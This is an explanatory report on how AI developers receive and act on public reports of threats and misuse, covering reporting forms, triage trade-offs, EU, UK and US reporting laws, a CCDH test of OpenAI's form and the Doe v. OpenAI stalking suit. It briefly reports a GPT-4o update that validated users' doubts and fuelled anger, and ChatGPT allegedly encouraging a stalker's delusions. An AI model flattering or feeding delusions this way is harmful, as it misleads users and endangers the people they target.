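# How AI Developers Should Handle Reports of Threats and Misuse From the Public

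## What is an external threat report, and who sends one?

AI developers are companies that build and run AI systems, such as OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. They learn about misuse and danger partly by searching their own systems and partly from external reports. An external report is a message in which a person or organisation outside the company (the reporter) says that someone is misusing the developer's system, that the system is behaving dangerously, or that it has some link to a threat against somebody. If the reporter accuses a particular account holder, that person is the reported user.

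Suppose a woman reports her former partner to a chatbot company. In three weeks, he has sent her forty emails and written to her employer accusing her of theft. A mutual friend has told her that he drafts all of these messages with the company's chatbot. She fills in the company's web form, attaches four of the emails, and gives his name and the email address he writes from.

Like every external report, her message goes through four steps. The first is receipt, in which the message arrives through an intake channel and the company confirms that it has it. She uses a web form, but other reports come through a button inside the product, an email address, a platform that pays outsiders for finding defects, or a private contact. The second is triage, in which a person or a program sorts reports by urgency, severity and credibility, which determines who will look at hers and when. During the third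 step, investigation, staff search for an account that matches the man's name or address, read its conversations and compare them with the four emails. The last step is action and a reply, in which the company decides what to do about the account, if anything, and tells the woman.

The process can fail at any of these points. The company may send an automatic confirmation but never read the message. Triage may put it behind several hundred less serious complaints. The investigator may find nothing because the man registered under another address. Or the company may close his account without telling her, and she goes on planning her days around a tool he no longer has. OpenAI makes promises about the first and last steps. People who submit its *Report Content* form should get a message confirming that it arrived, and in *Transparency & content moderation* the company promises to tell them,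 "as appropriate", whether it took enforcement action.

### What the developer sees and what the reporter sees

Internal detection is when a developer's automated tools or staff discover misuse without an external report. OpenAI's tools include classifiers (programs that sort text or images into categories), blocklists, and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal images. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a "dual-pillar framework" of proactive detection and user reporting. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude, and several can check one conversation at the same time, each for a different kind of harm. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online services, applies the same distinction to how companies count their moderation. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report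 Cover Letter* explains that a company counts moderation as its "own initiative" only if no official order or outside notice came before it.

The two routes give access to different facts. The company in the example has every prompt the man typed, with dates, including drafts he never sent and any question about where the woman now lives. The woman has seen none of this, but she knows that he has ignored a court order to stay away from her and has started parking in her street. No classifier can find those facts in his chats unless he mentions them. A request for help with a firm letter to a former partner reads much the same whether the writer wants his belongings back or has been following her home.

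OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that a user planning violence may never state the target, the means and the timing in a conversation, and says it keeps its criteria for contacting police flexible for this reason. It published the page eleven weeks after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI's automated system had found the attacker's account in June 2025, and the company closed it after human review. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI wrote that, on what it could see at the time, it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". This is the company's own account, and it has not given the chat logs to the Canadian government or the public. The account does show that reviewers who could read the conversations still had to guess about the user's life outside them.

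Developers also tend to detect only what they are looking for. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that in March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. According to the article, these emails were among the first signs of trouble, but the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, and were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. Volume also limits detection. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages.

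Reporters don't see everything, and some of them lie. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, studied reporting on Discord, a chat platform whose volunteer moderators cannot open private messages and must rely on what the people involved give them. Users often submit screenshots, which can be forged by copying someone else's username and picture. A chatbot developer is usually better placed than those moderators, because it holds the conversations and can check a reporter's story against them if it can find the right account. The same paper cites surveys in which nearly half of harassment victims knew their harasser, so victims often have context that the developer lacks. It also cites a finding that 47% of people who had experienced harassment chose not to report the harasser, so a developer cannot treat a low number of reports as evidence that threats and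 misuse are rare.

### Five kinds of reporter

Victims and their relatives can describe who the reported user is, what he has done before and what arrived in the post, and sometimes they have a police or court document. They rarely have the web addresses that the forms are built around. OpenAI asks for addresses leading directly to the content, where these are available, and warns that it may be unable to act without enough information. The woman in the example has no address to give because a private chat does not have a public one. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a plaintiff who sued OpenAI in April 2026 alleges that the company called her notice about a stalker serious and then did not restrict his account. The article also reports OpenAI's response that it was reviewing the filing and had suspended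 the relevant accounts.

A user who reports an answer is in nearly the opposite position. He has the conversation itself, and if he reports it with a button inside the product, the developer can see exactly which words he means. But he cannot tell whether the same thing is happening to other people. A single odd answer may be an accident, and only someone at the company can see that two hundred users have reported the same one. Users also don't always know that they are reporting a problem, and many of the people who wrote to Altman in March 2025 thought they were sending him wonderful news.

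Researchers mostly send flaw reports, which concern what a model or product can be made to do and need not accuse anybody. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy, written or implied, on safety, security or other undesirable effects. If a researcher finds a phrasing that gets the chatbot to write threats it would normally refuse, that is a flaw, even if nobody has yet used it to threaten anyone. The paper defines an incident as a real-world event that has already resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation, as the forty emails did. Safety engineers call conditions that may lead to an incident a "hazard", and security professionals call them a "vulnerability".

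A good flaw report explains how to reproduce the problem. Anthropic asks for enough detail to do this in *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Yet most of the 12 reporting systems in the survey collected only the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. The longest form had 53 fields and the shortest had seven. More fields speed up triage but discourage people from reporting, so no length suits both developers and reporters.

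Other companies and security teams see a different part of the same operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the company disrupted a scam network in Cambodia that year, in an investigation that began with a lead from the messaging service WhatsApp. The network used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling schemes and to impersonate police. Reports from other companies and security teams typically include account identifiers and a professional's judgement that several accounts are connected, but they may contain little about individual victims.

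Public bodies and charities bring expertise, and the police also have legal powers. Some of what they supply feeds into a developer's own detection systems rather than reporting a single case. For example, OpenAI (2025) lists a classifier from the non-profit Thorn and blocklists from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, as tools for detecting child sexual abuse material. Police more often request information than provide it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page records 28 emergency requests from governments for user data in the first half of 2026. A data request is not in itself an external report, but an emergency request may well be the first sign a developer gets that someone is in danger.

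### What a developer can do, and what it costs if the report is false

The woman's report may be true. It may also be mistaken, if the friend was guessing about the chatbot, or malicious, since a stalker could fill in the same form about his victim to get her account closed. If the report is false, the amount of harm depends on which measure the company takes.

| Measure | What the developer does | Cost if the report is false |
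|---|---|---|
| Warning | Tells the user that his conduct may break the rules | An innocent user feels watched and may stop asking legitimate questions |
| Limit | Blocks some replies, stops him sharing a chat, or suspends a feature | He loses part of a service he may pay for |
| Ban | Closes the account and tries to stop him opening another | He loses his access and perhaps his work |
| Model or filter change | Retrains or rolls back the model, or blocks a type of request | Every user loses some useful answers, though nobody stands accused |
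| Preserving records | Keeps chats that he could delete or that would expire | Private conversations stay on file for longer |
| Referral | Passes information about him to police or another authority | Police may question or visit an innocent person, and have read his chats |
| Notice to a person in danger | Tells the possible target about the threat | The target is afraid for no reason, and learns private things about him |

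Most of these have precedents. OpenAI's published enforcement measures range from warnings to account termination. The company also withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 after finding that the new version validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI admitted that it "didn't catch" the problem before launch. Preserving records matters when somebody needs them as evidence. Futurism's *Stalker's Best Friend* reports that the plaintiff in the stalking suit asked the court to make OpenAI keep her former partner's transcripts as well as suspend his accounts.

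If a report turns out to be false, the company can reverse a ban but not a police visit. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, though it does not divide these figures by how it learned of each case. Some measures also carry a risk when the report is true. For example, a warning may tell a violent man that his former partner has complained about him. If a developer has released a model for anyone to download and run, it has no accounts to close or chats to read, and it can do little except change the next version.

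### Missed dangers and mistaken measures

A developer can fail to act on a true report or act on a false one. Unless it gets more information, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 reports, 100 describe a real danger. Reviewers who have only the text of each report cannot reliably tell true reports from false ones, because some true reports are vague and some false ones are well written. If they act only on the most convincing reports, they might catch 60 of the real dangers and wrongly penalise 45 people. If they relax the standard, they might catch 90 but wrongly penalise 270. No choice of standard avoids this trade-off, because a looser standard also lets in false reports that look just like the additional true ones. But if the reviewers also read the reported users' conversations, they might catch 85 of the real dangers and wrongly penalise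 only 20 people, which is better than the strict standard on both counts.

The standard of evidence should depend on the measure. Let *p* be the probability that a report is true, *H* the harm that the measure would prevent if the report is true, and *F* the harm that it would do if the report is false. Acting does more good than harm, on average, when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *H*). If the two harms are equal, the developer should act only on reports that are more likely true than not. If *H* is nine times as large as *F*, a probability just above 10% is enough. So the same weak evidence can justify preserving a man's chats but not calling the police. People who agree on the formula can still disagree widely about how much harm a mistaken police visit does.

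The Tumbler Ridge case set off that disagreement in public. Canadian ministers wanted a lower bar for telling the police. OpenAI replied that "overenforcement" can distress young people and their families and raise privacy concerns, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Its concerns included officers turning up unannounced at a young person's home, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, the law firm that represents the plaintiff in the stalking suit. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told BetaKit that, hindsight aside, OpenAI's high standard sounded "quite reasonable". Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, said that a vast amount of what people type into chatbots could suggest some risk, and that police lack the expertise to evaluate much of it.

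Developers also try to discourage false reports. OpenAI requires reporters to attest that they are writing in good faith, and warns that it may act against people who send manifestly unfounded notices. Anthropic may, after a warning, stop processing notices from people who frequently send ones that are manifestly unfounded. These rules protect reported users, but they could also cause developers to miss real dangers, because a frightened person who writes repeatedly with little proof can look like a nuisance.

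### Action rate and time to action

Two metrics can be used to compare developers with one another and with older online services. The action rate is the share of reports that the developer acts on, beyond acknowledging receipt. If a company receives 200 reports about accounts and warns, limits or bans the account in 30 cases, its action rate is 15%. Time to action is the time between the arrival of a report and the first action taken on it. Article 15 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, in the text at Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, covers both metrics by requiring hosting services to publish how many notices they received, what action they took on them and the median time they needed. Automattic, the owner of the blogging site Tumblr, publishes all three.

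Neither figure shows how well a developer handles reports. A low action rate may mean that the developer ignores reports, or that most of them are unfounded or not covered by its rules. OpenAI notes that it closed some reports because it found no violation. A high rate may come from careless banning. Readers would need to know how many of the reports were true to tell these cases apart, and developers seldom publish anything about that.

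Time to action leaves out reports the developer never acted on, so a company can post a fast time by acting quickly on a few easy cases and ignoring the rest. OpenAI's method of averaging can also make responses look faster than most of them were. For each broad category of complaint, it takes the median of the subcategories' medians without weighting them by the number of reports. Suppose one subcategory has 1,000 reports and a median of 200 hours, and two others each have three reports and a median of one hour. The published figure for the category would be one hour, although nearly all the reports were in the subcategory with the 200-hour median.

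## How can the public report misuse to an AI developer, and what must the developer do by law?

Most of the large developers' reporting channels suit people who got a bad answer from a chatbot or found something harmful at a public web address. But the woman in the example has only the emails she receives, which her former partner drafts in private chats.

### How six companies take reports

The table compares the reporting channels for six companies' consumer chatbots in late 2026. SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI) now runs xAI's chatbot, Grok, under its own *Terms of Service*, although some help pages still carry xAI's name.

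| Company and chatbot | Main channels | Open to people without an account? | Can a reporter name a user? | Urgent route | Reply promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Thumbs-down menu; report buttons on shared chats, custom GPTs and adverts; web form | Yes | In free text | None found | Confirmation, and the outcome "as appropriate" |
| Anthropic, Claude | Thumbs-down button; report button on shared chats; web form; email | Yes, for content shared publicly | In an email | None found | None found |
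| Google, Gemini | Feedback buttons; problem report; legal-issue link; company-wide forms | Not for feedback or problem reports | None found | None found | None found |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Product feedback; "Report a concern" page; abuse portal | Unclear | None found | None found | None found |
| Meta, Meta AI | Forms for posted prompts, for sources and links, and for photos or videos that invade privacy | Unclear | None found | None found | None found |
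| xAI (SpaceXSI), Grok | "Report Issue" button; email; form for intimate images; X's own tools for posts on X | Yes, for intimate images | In an email | 48 hours, for intimate images only | Outcome, for intimate images |

Reporting buttons work best for users who can see the offending answer. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users to tap the thumbs-down under the message, choose "Select an issue" and then "Safety or Legal concern". Gemini users can mark a response as offensive or unsafe, or use a separate link to report a legal issue. According to Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps*, the company automatically attaches the conversation to users' feedback, and trained staff review it. A stalking victim can't use these buttons because the answer appears on the stalker's screen.

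People without an account have fewer options. Anyone can report a shared ChatGPT conversation without signing in, according to OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?*. Anthropic accepts reports from the public about content that a Claude user has shared publicly. Google requires people to sign in to send Gemini feedback or report a problem, though its *Find content feedback, and reporting & appeals tools* also lists company-wide forms for illegal content and child safety.

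None of the six appears to have a form designed for reporting a person. A 2025 version of Microsoft's *Abuse Report* portal sorts most complaints by the IP address, web address or domain involved. Its "Responsible AI" category also concerns a web address. Microsoft (2026) asks users to report harmful content in Copilot by sending feedback. Meta has a form for sources and links in its chatbot's answers, and Meta also takes privacy complaints about photos and videos. Parents can make a privacy complaint for a child under 13, but Meta won't act on a parent's request for a teenager unless the teenager is mentally or physically unable to report.

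The woman could at least name the man in an email, since it has no set fields to fill in. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans stalking and doxing (publishing someone's private details) and gives a support address for reporting violations. The company also uses that address for billing questions and appeals against bans, so someone would have to pick out her message. Anthropic's user-safety address, in a 2025 version of its documentation, is for reporting erroneous, biased or offensive responses from Claude, so it too is meant for people who have seen a response.

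Only reports of non-consensual intimate images have a short, fixed deadline. In *Reporting non-consensual intimate content* (2026), xAI promises to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to tell the reporter the outcome. Reporters don't need an account. None of the six developers appears to offer the public an urgent way to report a threat to someone's life. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* gives European users a phone number and an AI chat window for general enquiries only.

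Some companies also have country-specific forms, which a frightened person could easily mistake for the local place to report a dangerous user. OpenAI has one for the United Kingdom and one for Australia, and Google has one for the United Kingdom. All three are for complaints that the company itself is breaking the national online safety law. OpenAI aims to finish reviews within 10 business days in both countries. In the United Kingdom, according to OpenAI's *The UK Online Safety Act*, it follows up only if it needs more information or has more to share. OpenAI's *The Australian Online Safety Act* also refers people to the eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that investigates adult cyber abuse and helps to get material removed.

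### OpenAI's form, field by field

The woman's best route at OpenAI is the *Report Content* web form, where she first selects the type of problem. Researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested the form for *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. They were reporting answers they had read, and chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason and then a narrower category. The woman has never seen the chats she has to classify, so she can only pick whatever best describes the emails.

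The next field is for the web addresses of the content. She has none, so she leaves it blank. Mistral AI, a French developer outside the six, is stricter and asks anyone reporting a private chat to share it first, which in her case only the man she is reporting could do.

She has to put nearly everything she knows in the box for additional information. She can enter his name, the email address he writes from, the dates, the text of the emails, what the mutual friend told her and the terms of the court order. But OpenAI doesn't ask for any of this, so she has to guess what would help. His email address is probably the most useful item, but a reporter who didn't know that might leave it out and write at length about his character instead.

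OpenAI then asks whether she believes the "content or activity" is illegal and, if so, why, citing the specific law if possible. The word "activity" helps her because a polite-sounding draft may be lawful on its own even if the forty emails together amount to harassment. In England she could cite the Protection from Harassment Act 1997, though she may not know of it.

Before submitting, someone filing a report must attest that her information is truthful, accurate and complete. If a friend told her that the person she is reporting uses ChatGPT, she can honestly report what the friend said, but not that he actually uses it. This requirement might lead a careful person to give up, but it wouldn't stop someone from filing a malicious report.

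OpenAI keeps the report confidential between itself and the reporter, but if it acts on a violation of its policies, it notifies the "content owner" of the action. The notice would not include her name, but the man has been harassing one woman and could quickly guess that she reported him. As worded, the form has no obvious place for her to ask OpenAI to delay the notice, say that she is in immediate danger, or give a safe way to contact her.

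### The laws side by side

Some of these fields exist because European law calls for them. The table lists the main reporting duties. The first five rows cover reports from the public, and the last three cover what a developer must tell a government.

| Law | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 16 | Anyone's notice of illegal content on a hosting service | "Without undue delay"; no number of days | 6% of worldwide turnover | In force |
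| Same, Article 20 | A complaint about an online platform's decision | At least six months to complain; a "timely" answer | Same | In force |
| Same, Article 22 | A trusted flagger's notice to an online platform | Priority over other notices | Same | In force |
| UK Online Safety Act | A report or complaint about illegal content from a user or "affected person" | No number of days | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater | In force |
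| US Take It Down Act | A valid request to remove an intimate image published without consent | 48 hours | Over $50,000 per violation | In force for platforms since 19 May 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
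| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar incident | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### Notice and action under the Digital Services Act

Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, hosting services must provide a way to report illegal content and must decide on each report, a system called notice and action. Hosting services store information that users provide, at the users' request. Anyone may send a notice, with or without an account. The notice should explain why the content is illegal, give its exact electronic location, include the reporter's name and email address (except in child sexual abuse cases) and state that the reporter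 is acting in good faith. OpenAI's form follows this list closely. The service must then confirm receipt, decide carefully and tell the reporter what it decided and how to challenge the decision.

Articles 20 and 22 apply only to online platforms, which are hosting services that also spread users' information to the public. A platform must let people, including people whose notices it rejected, contest its decisions free of charge, and it cannot leave these complaints entirely to software. It must also give priority to notices from trusted flaggers, which are expert organisations approved by a national regulator.

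Only parts of a chatbot clearly fit these definitions. Anthropic publishes its reports under the Act for "certain features of Claude.ai". Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue in *Between search and platform* that custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that paying users can build and publish, fit the platform definition well because any registered user can find and open the public ones. A private chat fits less well than a shared chat, which they think falls just short because people need the link to reach it.

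On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a status for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing had held that status before, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). OpenAI has since raised its count of people using ChatGPT's search feature to 185.6 million. Anthropic said its services were well below the threshold for the six months to October 2025.

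Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. The classification had been in doubt because the Act predates mainstream chatbots. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) had argued for it, reasoning that the law should classify a service by what it does, even if it writes an answer where older search engines list links.

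Once designated, OpenAI must assess risks every year and before launching major new features, and give approved researchers access to data, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* also lists independent audits and fines of up to 6% of global turnover. The risks to assess include illegal content and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being. These added duties do not yet bind OpenAI, which has four months from notification to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, while both law firms put it in January 2027.

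None of this gives an individual reporter a new right to an answer, but it does affect reports indirectly. Article 35 of the Act lists measures that a designated company can take against the risks it has found, including faster and better processing of notices, especially those about hate speech and "cyber violence". If OpenAI concluded that it was handling such notices badly, it would have to address the problem.

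Article 16 applies to hosting services, but the Act does not specify whether a search engine is one. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that it is, because search engines store queries to personalise results, but they acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus. OpenAI still offers an Article 16 form, and in its report for 2024 it described taking outside reports partly under the Act and partly by choice.

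### British and American rules on published content

The UK Online Safety Act comes closest to recognising someone in the woman's position. It requires services to take complaints from users and from "affected persons", which includes people in the UK who don't use the service but are the subject of the content. Ofcom, the British regulator, repeated in October 2026 that the existing duties remain fully in force, according to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*.

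The Act regulates search services and services on which users can come across each other's content, so ChatGPT's web search and shared links bring parts of ChatGPT under the Act. Ofcom interprets the Act as excluding a chatbot that interacts only with its own user, doesn't search several websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. The government said in February 2026 that it would extend the Act's illegal content duties to all chatbots. Even then, a victim would have to show that the chats contained illegal content, which is hard without having read them.

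The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US federal law, sets the clearest deadline but covers only intimate images published without the person's consent, including those made with AI. A platform must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, a statement that the person did not consent, and enough information to find the image. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the rule.

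It applies to services that mainly provide a forum for users' content, or that regularly publish such images. Whether a chatbot is such a forum is debatable, and an image that never leaves a private chat may not count as published. xAI's promise goes further and covers images that Grok has generated, including those in conversations, whether or not anyone has posted them.

Who receives the report still depends on where the image appears. SpaceXSI's terms do not apply to Grok on the social network X, which has its own terms. The Australian regulator eSafety directs people to X's reporting tools if Grok's output is posted there. In the EU, the user taps the three dots on the post and then "Report EU illegal content", as shown in *How to Report Illegal Content in Posts on the X App* (2025) by the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

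### Incidents that developers must report to governments

The three remaining laws require developers to report serious events to a public authority. A developer may first learn of an event from a member of the public, but must report it only if the event meets the legal definition.

The EU AI Act has the widest definition of a serious incident. It covers any incident in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. The duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones.

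A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can comply with the law. According to a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, companies that sign the code agree to monitor outside sources, such as the press and incident databases, and to give users and third parties clear ways to report incidents. The institute found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

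OpenAI has a form for inquiries about the EU AI Act, but it takes only requests for model documentation and complaints about copyright. OpenAI's *Submit an EU AI Act inquiry* directs anyone with a "security issue or incident" to the company's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, which asks for an encrypted report. A security researcher can manage that, but the sister of someone who has been hurt probably won't, and she may not think of what happened as a security issue.

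California's SB 53 sets a much higher threshold. Its critical safety incidents include harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single event involving, for example, a biological weapon or a model acting without human oversight. They also include a death or injury that results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or from a loss of control over it, and cases where a model deceives its developer in ways that raise catastrophic risk. The law does require the state's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for anyone to report such an incident directly. New York's RAISE Act, after amendments, largely follows California's definitions.

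SB 53's 24-hour rule shortens the reporting deadline only for an event that is already a critical safety incident. A user's plan to kill one person would not normally qualify, so the rule does not create a general duty to warn about threats to life.

### Private chats

Under these laws, the woman's report has little legal force. Her former partner has not published his drafts on the chatbot service, so other users can't see them, and they contain no intimate image. Nobody has died, and even if the harassment has made her seriously ill, the developer could argue that a chatbot writing an ordinary-looking email is not an "incident" under the AI Act. Harassment of one person also falls far below California's threshold. Even if OpenAI believed her report, it would have no clear duty under these reporting laws to look for his account, close it or reply to her, though it could choose to do so under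 its own terms of use.

The lawyers Lorente and Gardhouse read European law differently and argue that ChatGPT is also a hosting service for private prompts. They reason that users provide the prompts and at least implicitly ask for them to be stored, because they expect to return to old conversations and continue them. They also point out that the Act uses the term "direct request" to describe what an online platform does, but has no such wording for storage by a hosting service.

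Lorente and Gardhouse attribute the opposing view to Hacker and colleagues (2023), who argue that a chatbot's users request information and hardly provide it, since the model writes the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers but not for users' prompts. Under their reading, the definition would cover the man's instruction to make the woman look like a thief, which is also the better evidence of his intent, but not the finished email to her employer.

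If courts accepted this reading, OpenAI would have to decide on her notice in the EU and tell her the result. She could not give the content's exact location, but Article 16 also allows for other identifying information suited to the type of service, and his name and email address might be enough. The Act's definition of illegal content would also help her, because it includes information that is unlawful "in relation to an activity", such as stalking. Most importantly, Article 18 would require OpenAI to inform the police or courts promptly if it became aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Articles 20 and 22 would still not apply, because a private chat does not reach the public.

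ChatGPT's DSA designation could have a similar but weaker effect. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that OpenAI must assess risks from its search service and "related systems", and they see a case for including the chat function among those systems. If it is included, OpenAI would have to consider how private chats contribute to harms such as gender-based violence, but it would have no duty to any particular victim.

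The Commission has not settled the matter. One of its officials told Agence Europe (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*) that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the Commission's decision on ChatGPT does not appear to separate search from chat. They compare it to the designation of Snapchat, which was based on the app's social network and not on its private messaging.

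## How quickly and how reliably have AI developers acted on reports?

OpenAI promises to confirm reports submitted through its web form, but it sets no deadline for dealing with them. Its help page for European users says only that it aims to answer queries in a "timely and proportionate" manner. People outside the company can't easily check whether it does. Someone who files a report knows whether she got an answer and may notice if the messages she complained about stop, but she can't see whether anyone read her report or looked up the account.

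### Twenty reports from a fictional 13-year-old

The Center for Countering Digital Hate tested how OpenAI responds to reports by submitting some itself. On 16 September 2025, its researchers used a ChatGPT account in the name of Mimi, an invented 13-year-old girl from Dublin, and used software to make the account appear to be in Ireland. They held two conversations with the chatbot, one about self-harm and suicide and one about eating disorders. When it did not answer readily, they sometimes added that the answer was for a presentation. The next day, they reported the 20 answers they considered most harmful, each separately, through OpenAI's web form. They then monitored Mimi's inbox for replies for two weeks.

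CCDH received one reply, on 24 September, seven days after the reports. According to CCDH, the reply didn't identify which of the 20 reports it was answering, address the harmful answers or offer a next step. The group released its findings at the end of October, while the European Commission was still deciding whether to designate ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (Brandstätter, 2025, *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*). OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the findings.

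One reply to 20 reports is a rate of 5%, but the test is too small to establish the true rate. Even if the reports had been a random sample of everything OpenAI receives, the result would be compatible with a reply rate anywhere from below 1% to about 25%. In fact, they all came from one account on one day, and the researchers filed them all under "Violence and self-harm". If OpenAI groups reports by account, its staff may have seen a single case and answered it once. The reply mentions no particular report, which fits that explanation but also fits a stock message.

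The grouping explanation would not fully excuse OpenAI. CCDH doesn't mention receiving the promised confirmations, though it may have left automatic receipts out of its count. The delay is also hard to justify. An account holder who had given her age as 13 reported answers about suicide and waited a week for the first response, which would have been too long for a real girl in danger.

The researchers measured replies, which don't show whether OpenAI acted. OpenAI could have adjusted a filter without telling Mimi, or written to her without changing anything. The researchers would have come closer to measuring how often OpenAI acts if they had asked the same questions again a month later. They could also have shared the conversations through public links and checked whether the links stayed up, since OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 lists disabling a shared link among the company's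 measures. A larger test would need many accounts in several countries and several kinds of complaint. It would also need to include reports of harmless answers, because otherwise a company that acted on every report would get a perfect score.

The test also provides little evidence about how developers handle reports of one person threatening another. Mimi was a user complaining about answers she had received herself, so OpenAI didn't have to identify another user or weigh conflicting accounts.

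### What the companies count

As the Digital Services Act requires, OpenAI and Anthropic both publish figures on notices. They use spreadsheets that follow a European Commission template and publish a short text alongside them. The texts contain no totals for notices, so readers can't calculate an action rate or a time to action from them. The companies do explain in the texts what they count, and those definitions limit what any total could show.

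| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period | January to December 2025 | May to December 2025 |
| Products covered | ChatGPT, ChatGPT's web search, custom GPTs, a forum for developers, and the first version of the video generator Sora | "Some aspects" of Claude.ai |
| Region | European Union | European Union |
| Notice totals in the accompanying text | None | None |

Neither company's figures would include the woman with the forty emails if she and her former partner lived in England or California. Even in the EU, a complaint about a private chat might not count as a notice under the Act. Anthropic's report leaves out the parts of Claude.ai that the company considers not covered by the Act, as well as other companies' products that run on Claude. Anthropic also says the template is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.ai.

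OpenAI sorts notices by the category the reporter chose. If someone selected "violence" and the reviewer found harassment instead, OpenAI would act on the harassment but still count the notice under violence. The category totals therefore measure what people complained about, not what OpenAI found. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it classifies reports when nobody can find the account, which is probably the most common way for a stalking victim's report to fail. If it counts them as unfounded, a low action rate could result from OpenAI's failure to find accounts, but readers would attribute it to poor reports from the public.

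OpenAI gives no median time for a category that received only one notice, so rare cases can be missing from the timing figures. A "0 hours" entry means that the median was between one minute and half an hour. That speed suggests that software handled many of the notices, though a person could deal with an obvious case in that time.

Comparing external reports with internal detection would be even harder. In its tables on moderation it initiated itself, OpenAI counts warnings under the same heading as service suspensions. It may also count several actions against a single piece of content, such as removing the content and closing the account. The number of suspensions listed therefore doesn't show how many people lost access.

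The companies' main statistics pages give precise figures on other subjects. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for child abuse reports. It also received 146 government requests that sought the content of users' chats and 620 that sought only other user data. OpenAI's page doesn't give the number of reports it received from the public.

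Anthropic comes closer to publishing the necessary data, but only for child safety. It sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the same half-year, of which 12,614 came from matching images against known ones and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new ones. So Anthropic already records how it discovered at least one kind of abuse. If it broke down its account bans in the same way, readers could see how many began with an external report. They would still need the total number of external reports received to calculate the share that led to action.

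### Doe v. OpenAI

The most detailed public record of a single report comes from the stalking suit against OpenAI. The plaintiff, a San Francisco woman suing as Jane Doe, alleges that her former boyfriend, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, became convinced with ChatGPT's encouragement that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. After she left him, he used the GPT-4o model to write dozens of documents that looked like psychological assessments of her. One put his integrity score at 96% and hers at 26%. He sent such documents to her family, friends and business contacts.

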